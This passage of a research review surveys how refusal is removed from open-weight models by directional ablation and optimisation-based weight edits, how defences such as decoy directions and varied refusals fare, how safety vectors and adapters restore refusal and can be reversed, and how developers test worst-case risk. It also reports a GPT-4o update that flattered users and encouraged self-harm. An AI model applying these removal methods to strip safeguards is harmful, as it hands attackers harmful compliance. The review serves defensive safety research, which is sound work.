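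The version that refused most before the edit was among those that lost many refusals, so a high refusal rate at release doesn't reliably predict how many refusals will survive. Tags and refusal examples each helped when added to filtered and rewritten text. The researchers conclude that combining several kinds of safety data spreads the safety signal through the model, and that training on refusals alone is the most fragile approach.

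The second half of that conclusion goes beyond the experiment, because none of the six versions used refusal examples alone. The version that added them to filtered and rewritten text did comparatively well. The researchers also didn't measure how widely the signal was spread. They used 50 harmful prompts per model and one method of removing refusal, so the order of the best versions may not be real, though the large differences probably are.

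Among the larger models, Llama-3.3-70B lost the most refusals and GLM-4-9B lost some, while Qwen3-14B lost none. Qwen3 may be robust, or this edit may just have been poorly suited to it.

### Is removal getting harder?

The developer of one removal method says that older models lose their refusals easily, while the newest ones often resist directional ablation. Young (2026) tested this claim in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, using an older and a newer model from each of four families and a pair of smaller Qwen models. Young edited each model with three or four direction-based methods. A further method, from the developer who made the claim, fits a change to each chosen weight matrix by numerical optimisation instead of looking for a refusal direction. It only loosely fits the definition of a gradient-free edit, since the optimiser uses gradients, though it never trains the model as a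 whole.

The table shows the share of 972 harmful prompts that the older and newer models refused, as classified by the judge model WildGuard. The middle column shows the average across the direction-based methods.

| Older → newer model | Unedited (%) | After direction-based edits (%) | After optimisation-based edit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3.8-27B | 76.8 → 89.9 | 31.3 → 42.1 | 6.1 → 40.4 |
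| Gemma-2-27B → Gemma-4-31B | 88.3 → 89.3 | 61.4 → 66.1 | 26.6 → 0.6 |
| OLMo-2-32B → Olmo-3.1-32B | 83.2 → 84.1 | 21.5 → 58.3 | 13.3 → 10.8 |
| Mistral-Small-2409 → Mistral-Small-3.2 | 55.7 → 73.6 | 14.5 → 13.2 | 4.9 → 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3.5-4B | 72.1 → 88.5 | 24.8 → 42.1 | 4.7 → 18.9 |

At least one method cut refusal below 20% in all ten models except the older Gemma, where the lowest rate was 26.6%. Removal became clearly harder from the older model to the newer one only in the OLMo family, and only for the direction-based methods. The two OLMo models refused almost equally often before editing, so the newer one's slightly higher starting rate can't explain the difference. WildGuard shares a developer and some training data with OLMo, but a judge from another developer found nearly the same increase, 32 points compared with WildGuard's 37.

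The other families give weaker evidence. Before any edit, the newer Qwen and Mistral models refused 13 to 18 points more than their predecessors, which accounts for most or all of the refusal the newer Qwen models kept after the direction-based edits. In the Gemma pair, the small increase came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code that Young had helped to compile. The newer Gemma model kept 49 points more refusal than the older one on those prompts but 7 points less on the public test sets.

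The results also depend heavily on chance, because each method searches many possible edits and can end up with a different one each time. When Young repeated the search for the small Qwen pair, refusal changed by a median of 9.4 points and in one case by 25.2. The 14-point rise after the optimisation-based edit disappeared. Young ran each search on the larger models only once, so the 34-point rise for the larger Qwen pair could partly be due to chance.

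An auditor who tried only one method could wrongly conclude that a model's refusal can't be removed. The simplest direction-based edit left Gemma-4-31B refusing 90.1% of the prompts, slightly more than before, but the optimisation-based edit reduced refusals to 0.6%.

A determined person may be able to reduce refusal below even the lowest figures in the table. Young also tested eight edited models that other people had published, and four of them refused less than Young's best version of the same model. One of the four, a version of Olmo-3.1-32B, refused 0.7% of the prompts, against 10.8% for Young's best. The average ability of these four models changed by less than a point.

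The older and newer models also differ in size, architecture and training data, so Young's comparison can't show whether better safety training made the newer OLMo model more resistant.

### Why the usual scores mislead

People who make these edits generally judge success by two quick measures. They count stock refusal phrases at the start of each reply, and they check how far the edit has shifted the model's probabilities for the first token of its replies to harmless prompts. The second measure, called first-token divergence, is meant to detect damage to the model.

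Averaged across Young's 42 main edited models, the refusal rate from matching phrases in the first 100 tokens differed from WildGuard's by half a point. For individual models, the two rates differed by an average of 7 points, with phrase matching higher for some models and lower for others. Over the full reply, phrase matching found 8.4 points more refusals than WildGuard, largely because edited models often answer the request and add a disclaimer later.

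Editing made phrase matching less reliable. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was 0.73 between phrase matching and WildGuard on the unedited models and 0.39 on the edited ones. Two judge models had a kappa of 0.82 with each other on the edited models. No human checked these replies, so the judges may share errors. Agnihotri and colleagues did compare judges with human labels, on 200 replies, and found a correlation of 0.98 for ChatGPT5 and about 0.75 for phrase matching.

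First-token divergence was no better at predicting damage. Across 56 edited models, its correlation with the change in ability was −0.03, compared with −0.48 for a measure that compared the models over whole replies. This makes sense because an edited model can begin a reply to a programming question just as the original would and then write code that doesn't work. Most edits did little harm, with average ability changing by between −4.2 and +0.9 points in the 42 main models. But in an additional test, one edited version of Gemma-4-31B scored 53 points lower on a programming benchmark, even though its first-token divergence was within Young's limit.

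### What the edit changes and what it leaves

The edit mainly makes the model more willing to answer requests, including harmless ones. Young found that over-refusal fell significantly in 41 of the 42 edited models, which helps explain why people with no bad intentions download them.

Removing refusal by ablation leaves most of the model's knowledge intact. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that ablating Llama-3.1-8B lowered its MMLU score only from 68.0 to 67.0. Ablation also adds no knowledge, so a model that never learned how to do something dangerous still can't explain it. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data could therefore limit harm even after refusal training has been undone.

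Removing refusal can make a model much more willing to carry out harmful requests without making it much better at them. Young cites a 2026 experiment in which removing a single direction raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but raised the model's score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another experiment, edited coding models agreed to insert vulnerabilities into software, but how often they succeeded depended on their size. In Young's own tests, a separate classifier labeled about 75% of the non-refusals harmful. The rest presumably dodged the question or gave nothing useful.

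Editing a model's weights also has no effect on a separate classifier that a company runs to check requests before they reach the model. But anyone running their own copy of the model can leave the classifier out, so it protects only hosted services.

### Spreading refusal more widely

If refusal is easy to remove because it depends on one direction, one defence is to make it depend on several. Abu Shairah and colleagues attribute the dependence on one direction to the short, formulaic refusals that models learn, most of which begin with something like "I cannot provide". They fine-tuned three models on 4,289 harmful prompts with longer replies, each containing a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical explanation. They added 5,711 ordinary instructions to preserve general ability. The table shows scores before and after ablation.

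| Model | Refusal, ordinary (%) | Refusal, long-refusal training (%) | MMLU, ordinary | MMLU, long-refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0 → 20.7 | 100.0 → 92.7 | 47.5 → 46.8 | 46.4 → 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.1 → 15.1 | 100.0 → 90.9 | 65.6 → 64.0 | 65.0 → 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.8 → 13.6 | 100.0 → 96.7 | 60.9 → 59.6 | 59.6 → 54.4 |

The training itself lowered MMLU scores by about a point. Ablation then damaged two of the three models more than usual, which helps the defender because it suggests that refusal had become harder to separate from other abilities.

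The refusal scores may be somewhat too high. The judge only classified replies as safe or unsafe, so a reply that gave the neutral overview without refusing could still have been classified as safe. About 11% of the ablated Llama model's replies were also incoherent. The researchers removed only one direction at a time, which is the attack the defence was designed to resist.

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, looked for the cause in the opening words. The study uses a measure called stable rank, which shows how concentrated a set of vectors is:

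stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

The σ values are the strengths of the vectors along perpendicular directions, listed from largest to smallest. The stable rank is 1 if the vectors all lie along one direction, and 3 if their strength is split equally among three. In OLMo-2-1B, the activation changes linked to refusal had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3.

Labunets proves that the stable rank of the first words a model is trained to produce is 1 divided by the share of the most common one. The stable rank is therefore 1 if every refusal starts with "I" and 16 if there are 16 equally common openings. Labunets hypothesizes that varied openings push the model's activations in more directions during training. To test this, Labunets trained copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different openings, and compared the copies once each refused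 about 60% of the questions. The stable rank was higher in copies trained with more openings, and removing a single direction had less effect on them.

Young suggests that something similar might explain the newer OLMo model's resistance, but didn't measure it. Labunets thinks varied refusals are unlikely to be a complete defence, but didn't test removing several directions. Robust training doesn't always spread refusal. In a study Young cites, adversarial safety training of a 7B model moved refusal to an earlier layer, where it remained concentrated in a few directions.

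### Defences built for a different attack

Kuo and colleagues tested whether two defences meant to protect open-weight models from harmful fine-tuning also stop ablation. TAR trains a model to keep refusing after simulated fine-tuning attacks, while SEAM makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities.

SEAM hardly helped. Llama-3.1-8B with SEAM gave harmful answers to at most 2% of requests before ablation and to between 73% and 96% afterwards, depending on the benchmark. TAR did better in one experiment, where the rate of harmful answers on BeaverTails rose from 5% to 26%, but the rate was 83% in a second experiment in the same paper. TAR also lowered the model's MMLU score from 68.0 to 47.4.

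These figures overstate what one edited model would do, because the researchers made 96 edited versions of each model and counted a request as answered if any version answered it. A single version of the SEAM model, chosen using separate prompts, still failed seriously on two of the three benchmarks. It gave harmful answers to 58% of requests on BeaverTails and 84% on AdvBench, but only 8% on HarmBench.

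The team then trained models against simulated ablation. This reduced the rate of harmful answers after ablation from 93% to 49% in a 1B Gemma model and from 99% to 65% in Llama-3.1-8B. It did nothing to protect against fine-tuning, and the Gemma model began to refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none. Combining it with TAR gave the Llama model some protection against both attacks, but the model still gave harmful answers to 67% of requests after ablation and 43% after fine-tuning.

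### Hiding the refusal direction

Another approach leaves refusal where it is but makes it harder to find. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) adds a strong false signal on harmful requests, so that someone looking for the refusal direction removes the decoy instead. This takes about two minutes on one data-centre graphics processor and doesn't retrain the model's existing weights. Across six model families, the standard edit for removing refusal then produced harmful answers to fewer than 10% of requests. In Llama-3-8B the figure fell from 85% to 1.8%, and an automated removal tool's success rate fell from 88.7% to 18%.

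The decoy protects much less well against an attacker who knows about it and adapts. In the worst case, the defended Llama model answered 65% of harmful requests, compared with 58% under the best training-based defence. The decoy needs no training, but neither defence would stop a persistent attacker.

*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) disguises the refusal signal by replacing it with random substitutes and adjusting later weights to compensate. Refusal after ablation improved by only 2.2 points in Llama-3-8B but by 14.7 points in Gemma-2-9B, which also lost more general ability.

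Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker can't get the original model and won't fine-tune the protected one. A developer can meet the first condition by adding the decoy before release, but not for models already online, because anyone can edit the unprotected copy. Muhamed and colleagues, Abu Shairah and colleagues, Labunets, and Kuo and colleagues did not test their defences against the optimisation-based method, which doesn't need to find a refusal direction, so a decoy might not stop it.

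## Can weight arithmetic restore lost refusal?

Weight arithmetic can partly restore lost refusal. Adding weights from a safer related model can cut a fine-tuned model's harmful answers by more than half, often with little loss of its new skill. But most tests used plain harmful questions, several repairs made models refuse more harmless requests, and anyone who has the weights can undo the repair.

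### Adding a safety vector

Chat models often lose some of their refusal when someone fine-tunes them, even on harmless data. A safety vector is a task vector meant to put it back. It is an aligned model's weights minus those of an unaligned version of the same model:

δ = θ_aligned − θ_unaligned

θ_repaired = θ_fine-tuned + γδ

The coefficient γ sets the size of the dose. As with any merge, all the models must descend from the same base.

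Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models Are Homer Simpson!*, introduced this method under the name RESTA. They assume that fine-tuning makes a useful change τ and also takes an unwanted step back along the safety vector:

θ_fine-tuned = θ_aligned + τ − λδ

Adding γδ leaves −(λ − γ)δ, so the repair is exact when γ equals λ. But nobody knows λ, and too large a γ could make the model more cautious than the original. The equation also holds only if all the lost safety lies along one known line, which is doubtful because Ponkshe and colleagues found that safety is entangled with general learning.

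Bhardwaj and colleagues made θ_unaligned by training Llama 2 7B's chat version to answer 100 harmful questions, then subtracted its weights from those of the original chat model. With the raw pretrained model, the more obvious choice for θ_unaligned, the difference would also have included the effects of ordinary instruction training. The repair itself is gradient-free, but making the vector requires training and produces an unsafe model.

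The RESTA experiments used a single strength, γ = 0.5, on models fine-tuned for English, Chinese and Hindi instructions, code and mathematics. GPT-4 judged the replies. Averaged over the five fine-tunes and three existing sets of harmful questions, RESTA reduced harmful answers from 9.2% to 1.5% in fully fine-tuned models, and from 18.6% to 5.1% in models whose fine-tuning had trained only an adapter. The original chat model gave harmful answers about 1.5% of the time. The RESTA averages use the better result on each question set, with or without DARE. Without DARE, they are 1.6% and 6.2%.

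Task scores fell only slightly, by an average of 0.5% of their value in fully fine-tuned models and 2.4% in models trained with adapters. The largest drop with adapters was in coding and amounts to two of the test's 164 problems.

The repair worked less well in other languages. On harmful questions in Vietnamese, it cut the adapter-trained models' rate of harmful answers from 54% to 27%, compared with 10% for the original chat model. In Chinese, it cut the rate from 55% to 38%, compared with 15% for the original model.

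### Giving a specialist refusals it never had

Some specialists descend directly from a raw pretrained model and never learned to refuse. For these, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, propose MergeAlign:

θ_merged = θ_raw + τ_domain + τ_alignment

The alignment vector is the general chat model's weights minus the raw model's. The merge gives both vectors a coefficient of 1, so it keeps all of the refusal training. Hammoud and colleagues' safety-aware merging instead has to search for its coefficients.

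The team merged Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a medical and a financial model built on Llama-3-8B. In both fields, the merged model was about as safe as Llama-3-8B-Instruct and lost little specialist skill. The medical merge gave safe replies to 99.7% of BeaverTails prompts and scored 61.3 on medical tests. Training the medical model on human preferences instead gave 81% to 90% safe replies and medical scores of 58.6 to 60.3. Neither safety test measured over-refusal.

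SLERP merges of the same models were about 10 points less safe. Thakkar and colleagues suspect interference between the weights, but SLERP also keeps only part of the alignment vector, which may be enough to explain the difference.

MergeAlign worked on a Qwen2.5 coding model but failed on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where it lowered both safety and mathematical skill. The researchers suggest that mathematical reasoning is unusually sensitive to weight changes. Alternatively, the mathematics model may have moved too far from the common base, as may have happened in Yang and colleagues' 7B merges. Randomly dropping half of each task vector with DARE improved both scores, but the merge still failed.

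### Merging a model with its earlier self

Farn, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, use no safety data at all. They merge the fine-tuned model with the chat model it came from. If the fine-tuned model's share is α, a plain average gives

θ_merged = θ_chat + α(θ_fine-tuned − θ_chat)

This shrinks every change the fine-tuning made, useful or harmful, by the same factor. It can still be worthwhile if the model keeps the new skill at a factor small enough to remove the damage. Farn and colleagues report that merging reduced the loss of safety and improved performance on the new task.

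Another team got less favourable results when it reran this method. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) compared it and RESTA with their own method, which repairs only some layers. They trained adapters for four chat models on school mathematics (GSM8K) or biomedical questions (PubMedQA). The table shows the mathematics results, with harmful answers measured on DirectHarm, a set of direct requests.

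| | Chat model | Fine-tuned | RESTA | Merged with chat model | SafeMERGE | SafeMERGE with TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B: harmful answers (%) | 5.0 | 27.8 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| Llama-2-7B: maths solved (%) | 22.7 | 27.4 | 24.9 | 25.9 | 27.0 | 26.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: harmful answers (%) | 11.3 | 28.3 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 8.8 | 12.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: maths solved (%) | 73.8 | 78.2 | 74.2 | 77.1 | 78.5 | 74.2 |
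| Qwen2-7B: harmful answers (%) | 18.2 | 25.3 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 8.2 | 15.8 |
| Qwen2-7B: maths solved (%) | 58.4 | 70.1 | 60.7 | 69.3 | 72.9 | 60.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: harmful answers (%) | 14.2 | 22.1 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 10.1 | 15.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: maths solved (%) | 54.6 | 77.0 | 56.3 | 65.7 | 78.4 | 56.7 |

Qwen2.5 lost nearly all the mathematical ability it had gained when RESTA was applied, a far larger loss than Bhardwaj and colleagues found on Llama 2. Merging it with the chat model removed about half of the gain. Djuhera and colleagues didn't replicate either method exactly in these tests. They couldn't obtain RESTA's original harmful data, so they made their own vectors. Their formula for the other merge multiplies the chat model's weights by one half and adds them to the fine-tuned model's full weights, so it isn't an ordinary average.

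### Repairing only the layers that drifted

SafeMERGE first calculates V, the chat model's weights minus the raw model's, for each layer. It then checks how much of the layer's fine-tuning update ΔW lies along the directions in which alignment had changed that layer:

ρ = cosine similarity between ΔW and VVᵀΔW

If ρ is below a threshold, usually around 0.7, SafeMERGE blends the update with the matching update from a "safe model", which is the same chat model with extra training on up to 2,500 safety examples. At the chosen settings, the method blended 28 to 34 of the 56 to 64 adapter layers, though blending only eight reduced harmful answers substantially.

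Three of the four repaired models in the table gave fewer harmful answers than the chat models they came from, so the repair did more than restore lost refusal. The safe model adds new refusal training, much as healing on safety examples does after pruning. RESTA did not include this extra training in the comparison.

The layer test also cannot distinguish an update that repeated the alignment training from one that exactly reversed it. The numerator of its cosine formula works out as ‖VᵀΔW‖², which is never negative and is the same for ΔW and −ΔW. The test therefore finds layers that moved in unrelated directions but misses layers that moved backwards. It still beat picking layers by how far they had moved, a method that cut Llama-3.1's mathematics score to 42.1% and left 17.4% of its answers harmful.

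Replacing the linear blend with TIES worked for Llama 2 on mathematics and failed everywhere else. In Llama-3.1 and both Qwen models, the task score fell most of the way back to the chat model's, and harmful answers were more frequent than with the linear blend. On biomedical questions, Llama 2's accuracy dropped from 72.6% to 55.2%, the same as the chat model's. TIES seems to have discarded most of the new skill and most of the added safety in these models, but Djuhera and colleagues do not establish the cause.

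LED-Merging works on neurons rather than whole layers, and tries to keep those that matter for safety from conflicting with those that matter for the new skill.

### The price in needless refusals

Morrison, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Merge to Learn*, measured how much adding refusal to a model makes it refuse harmless requests too. They started with Llama 2 7B tuned on general instruction data, from which they had removed the refusals they could identify. They then used about 66,000 dangerous prompts paired with refusals to add refusal in three ways. They fine-tuned the model further, retrained it from the raw model on the old and new data together, or trained a separate refusal model and added its task vector. The safety score averages tests of toxicity, resistance to harmful requests and refusal of unsafe prompts. The scores below are approximate, calculated from published percentage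 changes.

| Method | Safety score | Harmless but dangerous-sounding requests answered (%) | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adding refusal | 50 | 99 | – |
| Further fine-tuning | 100 | 15 | 1,551 |
| Retraining | 94 | 60 | 12,311 |
| Adding a task vector | 87 | 93 | 517 |

Merging gave by far the best balance, but it also added the least safety, so part of its advantage may come from adding less refusal. Each row shows the best of five versions, and giving safety more weight would have favoured the other methods.

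Morrison and colleagues suggest setting the safety vector's coefficient to the size of the refusal dataset divided by the size of the general one, which is 0.24 here. With that setting, the model scored 89 on safety and answered 90% of the harmless requests, with no loss of general skill. When a coding vector and a science vector were also added, the safety score fell to 84 and the science skill disappeared. Safety vectors can evidently interfere with other vectors added to the same model.

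### An audit of public fine-tunes

The studies so far repaired models that researchers had damaged themselves, or specialist models from a few known makers. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, studied fine-tunes that other people had published on Hugging Face. They picked well-documented models with varied purposes from about 2,700 derivatives of four small base models. Their main panel has eight derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B and four of Qwen3-1.7B. They later added four derivatives of an 8B Llama model and four of a 27B Qwen model.

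The researchers tested each model on 15 benchmarks and grouped the results into four scores: safe handling of harmful requests, safe handling of requests for help with cyberattacks, acceptance of harmless requests, and general ability.

Fine-tuning had affected safety unevenly. The eight Llama derivatives averaged 4.9 points below their chat model on harmful requests and 4.8 points below on cyberattacks, but these averages include the raw pretrained model, which never had refusal training. Without it, the average losses are 3.1 and 0.6 points. Vikhr, a Russian-language fine-tune, was 6 points safer than the chat model on harmful requests. In the Qwen group, the average safety score didn't fall, but acceptance of harmless requests dropped by 20 points.

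Some of these results are hard to believe. One model in the Llama group had been abliterated to remove its refusals, yet it scored only 1.9 points lower on harmful requests. It also accepted slightly fewer harmless requests than before, although Young found that abliteration usually reduces over-refusal. Either this abliteration barely worked, or the scoring missed its effect.

The scoring is a serious weakness. Three judge models labelled each reply, and the majority label was used. All three agreed on only 22.4% of almost 276,000 replies, whereas three judges choosing at random between two labels would agree 25% of the time. The judges agreed more often on multiple-choice questions, so their agreement on open-ended harmful requests was presumably below 22.4%. Using one judge instead of the majority could turn a gain in safety into a loss. Han and Takahashi treat the direction of their results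 as evidence, but not the exact size.

### Strengthening the refusal direction

Their repair, the Safety Direction Adapter (SDA), makes a much smaller change than a safety vector. For each chosen weight matrix, it adds

ΔW = λv(vᵀW_chat)

Here v is a unit vector that separates the chat model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Multiplying an input by vᵀW_chat gives the component of the chat matrix's output along v, and the adapter adds a fraction λ of that component to the fine-tuned model's output. In the main version, each layer has its own v, and λ is 0.2 for the small models and 0.4 for the larger ones. Han and Takahashi calculate the adapter once per family and load the same file into every derivative. Arrows in the table show the derivatives' average before and after the repair.

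| Family | Harmful requests: chat model | Harmful requests: derivatives | Cyberattacks: chat model | Cyberattacks: derivatives | Harmless accepted: chat model | Harmless accepted: derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.8 | 50.9 → 59.3 | 61.0 | 56.1 → 59.1 | 27.4 | 30.0 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.0 | 64.7 → 68.2 | 62.3 | 60.1 → 69.0 | 46.4 | 26.3 → 24.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.6 | 66.0 → 67.2 | 74.9 | 66.6 → 70.5 | 35.1 | 31.3 → 26.9 |
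| Qwen3.5-27B | 55.0 | 52.7 → 58.3 | 66.5 | 66.6 → 69.6 | 44.6 | 41.1 → 33.5 |

In every family, both safety scores rose and acceptance of harmless requests fell. The trade-off was worst in the largest model, which gained 5.6 points on harmful requests and lost 7.6 on harmless ones. A stronger version, with one shared direction and λ = 1, raised the small Qwen derivatives' cyberattack score by 27 points but left them accepting fewer than 5% of harmless requests.

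General ability barely changed in the small models, but this is weak evidence, because the 1B chat model itself scored only 16.9 out of 100. At 27B, general ability fell by 2.5 points. Three of the eight small Llama derivatives, including Vikhr, also got worse overall, which the averages don't show.

The results depend a good deal on which harmless examples are used to calculate v. The main version used prompts from the over-refusal and general-ability benchmarks, and Vikhr's acceptance of harmless requests fell by 4.8 points after the repair. With everyday instructions instead, it rose by 1.2 points. A Qwen derivative went from a 4.2-point loss to a 4.5-point gain, but its safety improved less. Some of the over-refusal therefore comes from how v was calculated and may be avoidable.

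RESTA did about as well overall as SDA on the same eight Llama derivatives. It gained less on harmful requests (5.9 points, compared with 8.5), but it raised acceptance of harmless requests by 1.6 points, while SDA lowered it by 2.1. SDA is easier to distribute because its file is small and removable. But its directions were derived from 60% of the prompts in each benchmark and tested on the other 40%, so the results may not carry over to unfamiliar kinds of request.

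### Repairs under attack

Bhardwaj, Thakkar and Djuhera's teams all used fixed lists of harmful prompts. Han and Takahashi included some standard jailbreak prompts, but no attack that adapts to the repaired model.

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, did try such attacks. Their method, SPECTRA, changes at most two weight matrices in a single layer:

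1. Find the chat model's refusal direction, r.
2. Run harmful prompts through the fine-tuned model and record what the chosen matrix W writes.
3. Find the directions in which those outputs are strongest, and build a projector Π that keeps only the part of a vector lying along them.
4. Replace W with W + αrrᵀΠW.

Where the matrix previously output h for a given input, it now outputs h + (αrᵀΠh)r. The extra push towards refusal therefore depends on the input, and should be strong for harmful requests and weak for others. The projector alone can't guarantee this, since it kept 51% to 76% of all dimensions in the Llama models. But Chhabra and colleagues measured the push in a medical fine-tune of Llama 2 and found it much stronger on harmful prompts.

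The repaired models were five public fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 2 9B. GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply, was run afresh against them. GPTFuzz and TAP rewrite the prompt until the model complies. The last column uses plain harmful requests from each model's own field.

| Model | GCG succeeded (%) | GPTFuzz succeeded (%) | TAP succeeded (%) | Harmful requests in own field answered (%) |
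|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medical | 31 → 6 | 8.8 → 0 | 22 → 0 | 28.8 → 11.6 |
| Llama 2, law | 66 → 43 | 15 → 13 | 58 → 0 | 17.0 → 6.5 |
| Llama 2, finance | 62 → 47 | 7.8 → 7.8 | 28 → 0 | 8.5 → 7.1 |
| Gemma 2, medical | 36 → 0 | 68.6 → 7.0 | 36 → 0 | 20.0 → 5.4 |
| Gemma 2, finance | 66 → 1 | 64.7 → 0 | 8 → 10 | 71.8 → 7.0 |

This is the best evidence that weight arithmetic can do more than block plain harmful questions. The results are uneven, though, and GCG attacks still succeeded almost half the time against the repaired law and finance versions of Llama 2. Four of the five models had refused at least 99% of general harmful requests before the repair, so fine-tuning had mostly weakened their resistance to attack and their caution in their own field. The team tuned α and the size of the projector for each model, which may have inflated the results.

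The models lost little skill. Scores in their own fields changed by −2.2 to +3.3 points. The largest drop on a general test was 5 points, in the financial Gemma model, whose safety also improved the most.

Refusals of harmless instructions changed by between −0.8 and +1.3 percentage points. In the same comparison, SafeMERGE raised these refusals by 11 to 19 points, an increase that Djuhera and colleagues' tests of general ability would probably have missed. However, the harmless instructions came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions that Chhabra and colleagues had also used to calculate the refusal direction. Harmless requests that sound dangerous would be a harder test.

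The SPECTRA paper also examines what fine-tuning had damaged in the medical Llama model. Before the repair, the edited layer's output along the refusal direction was about a quarter smaller than in the chat model. Almost all of this loss came from the different signal it received from earlier layers, rather than from its own weights. SPECTRA leaves those earlier layers unchanged and compensates in the edited layer. The model refuses more, but it hasn't returned to its original state, and it may still fail to refuse requests where the compensation is too weak.

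### Taking the repair out again

Each repair is a fixed change to the weights, so anyone who has the original fine-tune can go back to it. SDA is designed to be removable. Someone who has only the model repaired with SDA or SPECTRA could use directional ablation, which removes everything the repair added if the directions match. The repaired model should therefore be no harder to abliterate than the damaged one. GCG, GPTFuzz and TAP attack through the prompt, so withstanding them is not evidence that a model resists weight edits. Han and Takahashi explicitly exclude attackers with access to the weights from their study.

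The formulas also imply that SPECTRA can't repair a model already abliterated along the same direction. SPECTRA amplifies the component along that direction in the model's own matrix, which abliteration would have removed. SDA could restore part of the signal, because its adapter carries the chat model's contribution.

A published repair could help an attacker. Han and Takahashi warn that an adapter that strengthens refusal can weaken it if someone reverses the adapter's sign, and they plan to release theirs only after a misuse review. Withholding it may not delay attackers for long, since the pair calculated the direction for a small model in one to two minutes on a single graphics processor.

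## What should a developer assume before releasing weights?

A developer should assume that someone will remove the model's refusals, because directional ablation takes little compute and usually works at least partly. The developer should therefore decide whether to publish based on what the model can do without them. Refusal training still helps people who use the model in good faith. But the developer tests one set of weights, while many users run merged, pruned or quantized versions that other people made at very little cost.

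The developer also can't recall a model after releasing its weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. When outside testers found that an April update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month.

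### Three testing policies

| Version tested | What the test shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The released model | How the model treats people who use it unaltered | Any ability that refusal hides |
| The model with refusal removed | What the model already knows and can do | Abilities that more training or a merge could add |
| The model after the strongest realistic modification | Roughly the most that a skilled attacker could get from it | Whether ordinary edits remove refusal by accident |

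Testing only the released model can be badly misleading, though it takes the least work. One of OpenAI's tests for gpt-oss asks for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored 0 because it refused to answer. After further training that removed its refusals and added biology skills, it beat the expert baseline of about 20%. The problem probably gets worse as models get larger. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the gap in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them grows with size.

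Testing with refusal removed is much more informative if the developer tries several removal methods, because Young found that one can fail on a model where another succeeds. Some edits also damage the model and make it look less capable than it is. OpenAI used further training instead of ablation, which brought refusals of unsafe prompts close to 0% without lowering the model's scores on general science questions.

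The third policy accounts for attackers who add skills as well as remove refusal. Skills can also be added without training. When Hammoud and colleagues merged Llama-3 with a biology model, the merged models scored higher than both original models on a biology benchmark. At least on that benchmark, they therefore answered biology questions better than Llama-3 would have with its refusals removed.

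None of these policies helps someone who makes a 4-bit copy and doesn't realise that it has stopped refusing. To help that person, a developer would need to make the edits that users are likely to make, such as 4-bit copies in the common formats and merges with popular specialist models, and measure refusal and over-refusal in each. This should take far fewer resources than worst-case training. The results could also be useful straight away. In Kadadekar's tests, refusal survived much better in some 4-bit formats than in others, so a developer who knew which ones could recommend a format.

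The methods for such tests are immature. Casper and colleagues list merging, pruning, quantisation and model editing among the changes a full assessment should cover, but most research on tampering has tested only fine-tuning. Results also vary with the attack's settings, and researchers have not agreed on a set of attacks. *TamperBench* (2026) is one attempt at a standard, and its first results cover 21 open-weight models and nine attacks. The most damaging attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes the model to comply when a request comes with a jailbreak.

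### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough published example of the third policy. The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars for computing, but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They then acted as that attacker by training a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b with OpenAI's own methods.

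For biology, the researchers trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles. They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, then OpenAI's leading closed model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

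The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. On four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

After cybersecurity training, scores on professional-level puzzles rose only slightly, within the margin of error, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Removing refusals made no difference because the original gpt-oss had never refused a cybersecurity test. The models failed mostly for general reasons, such as using time and tools poorly.

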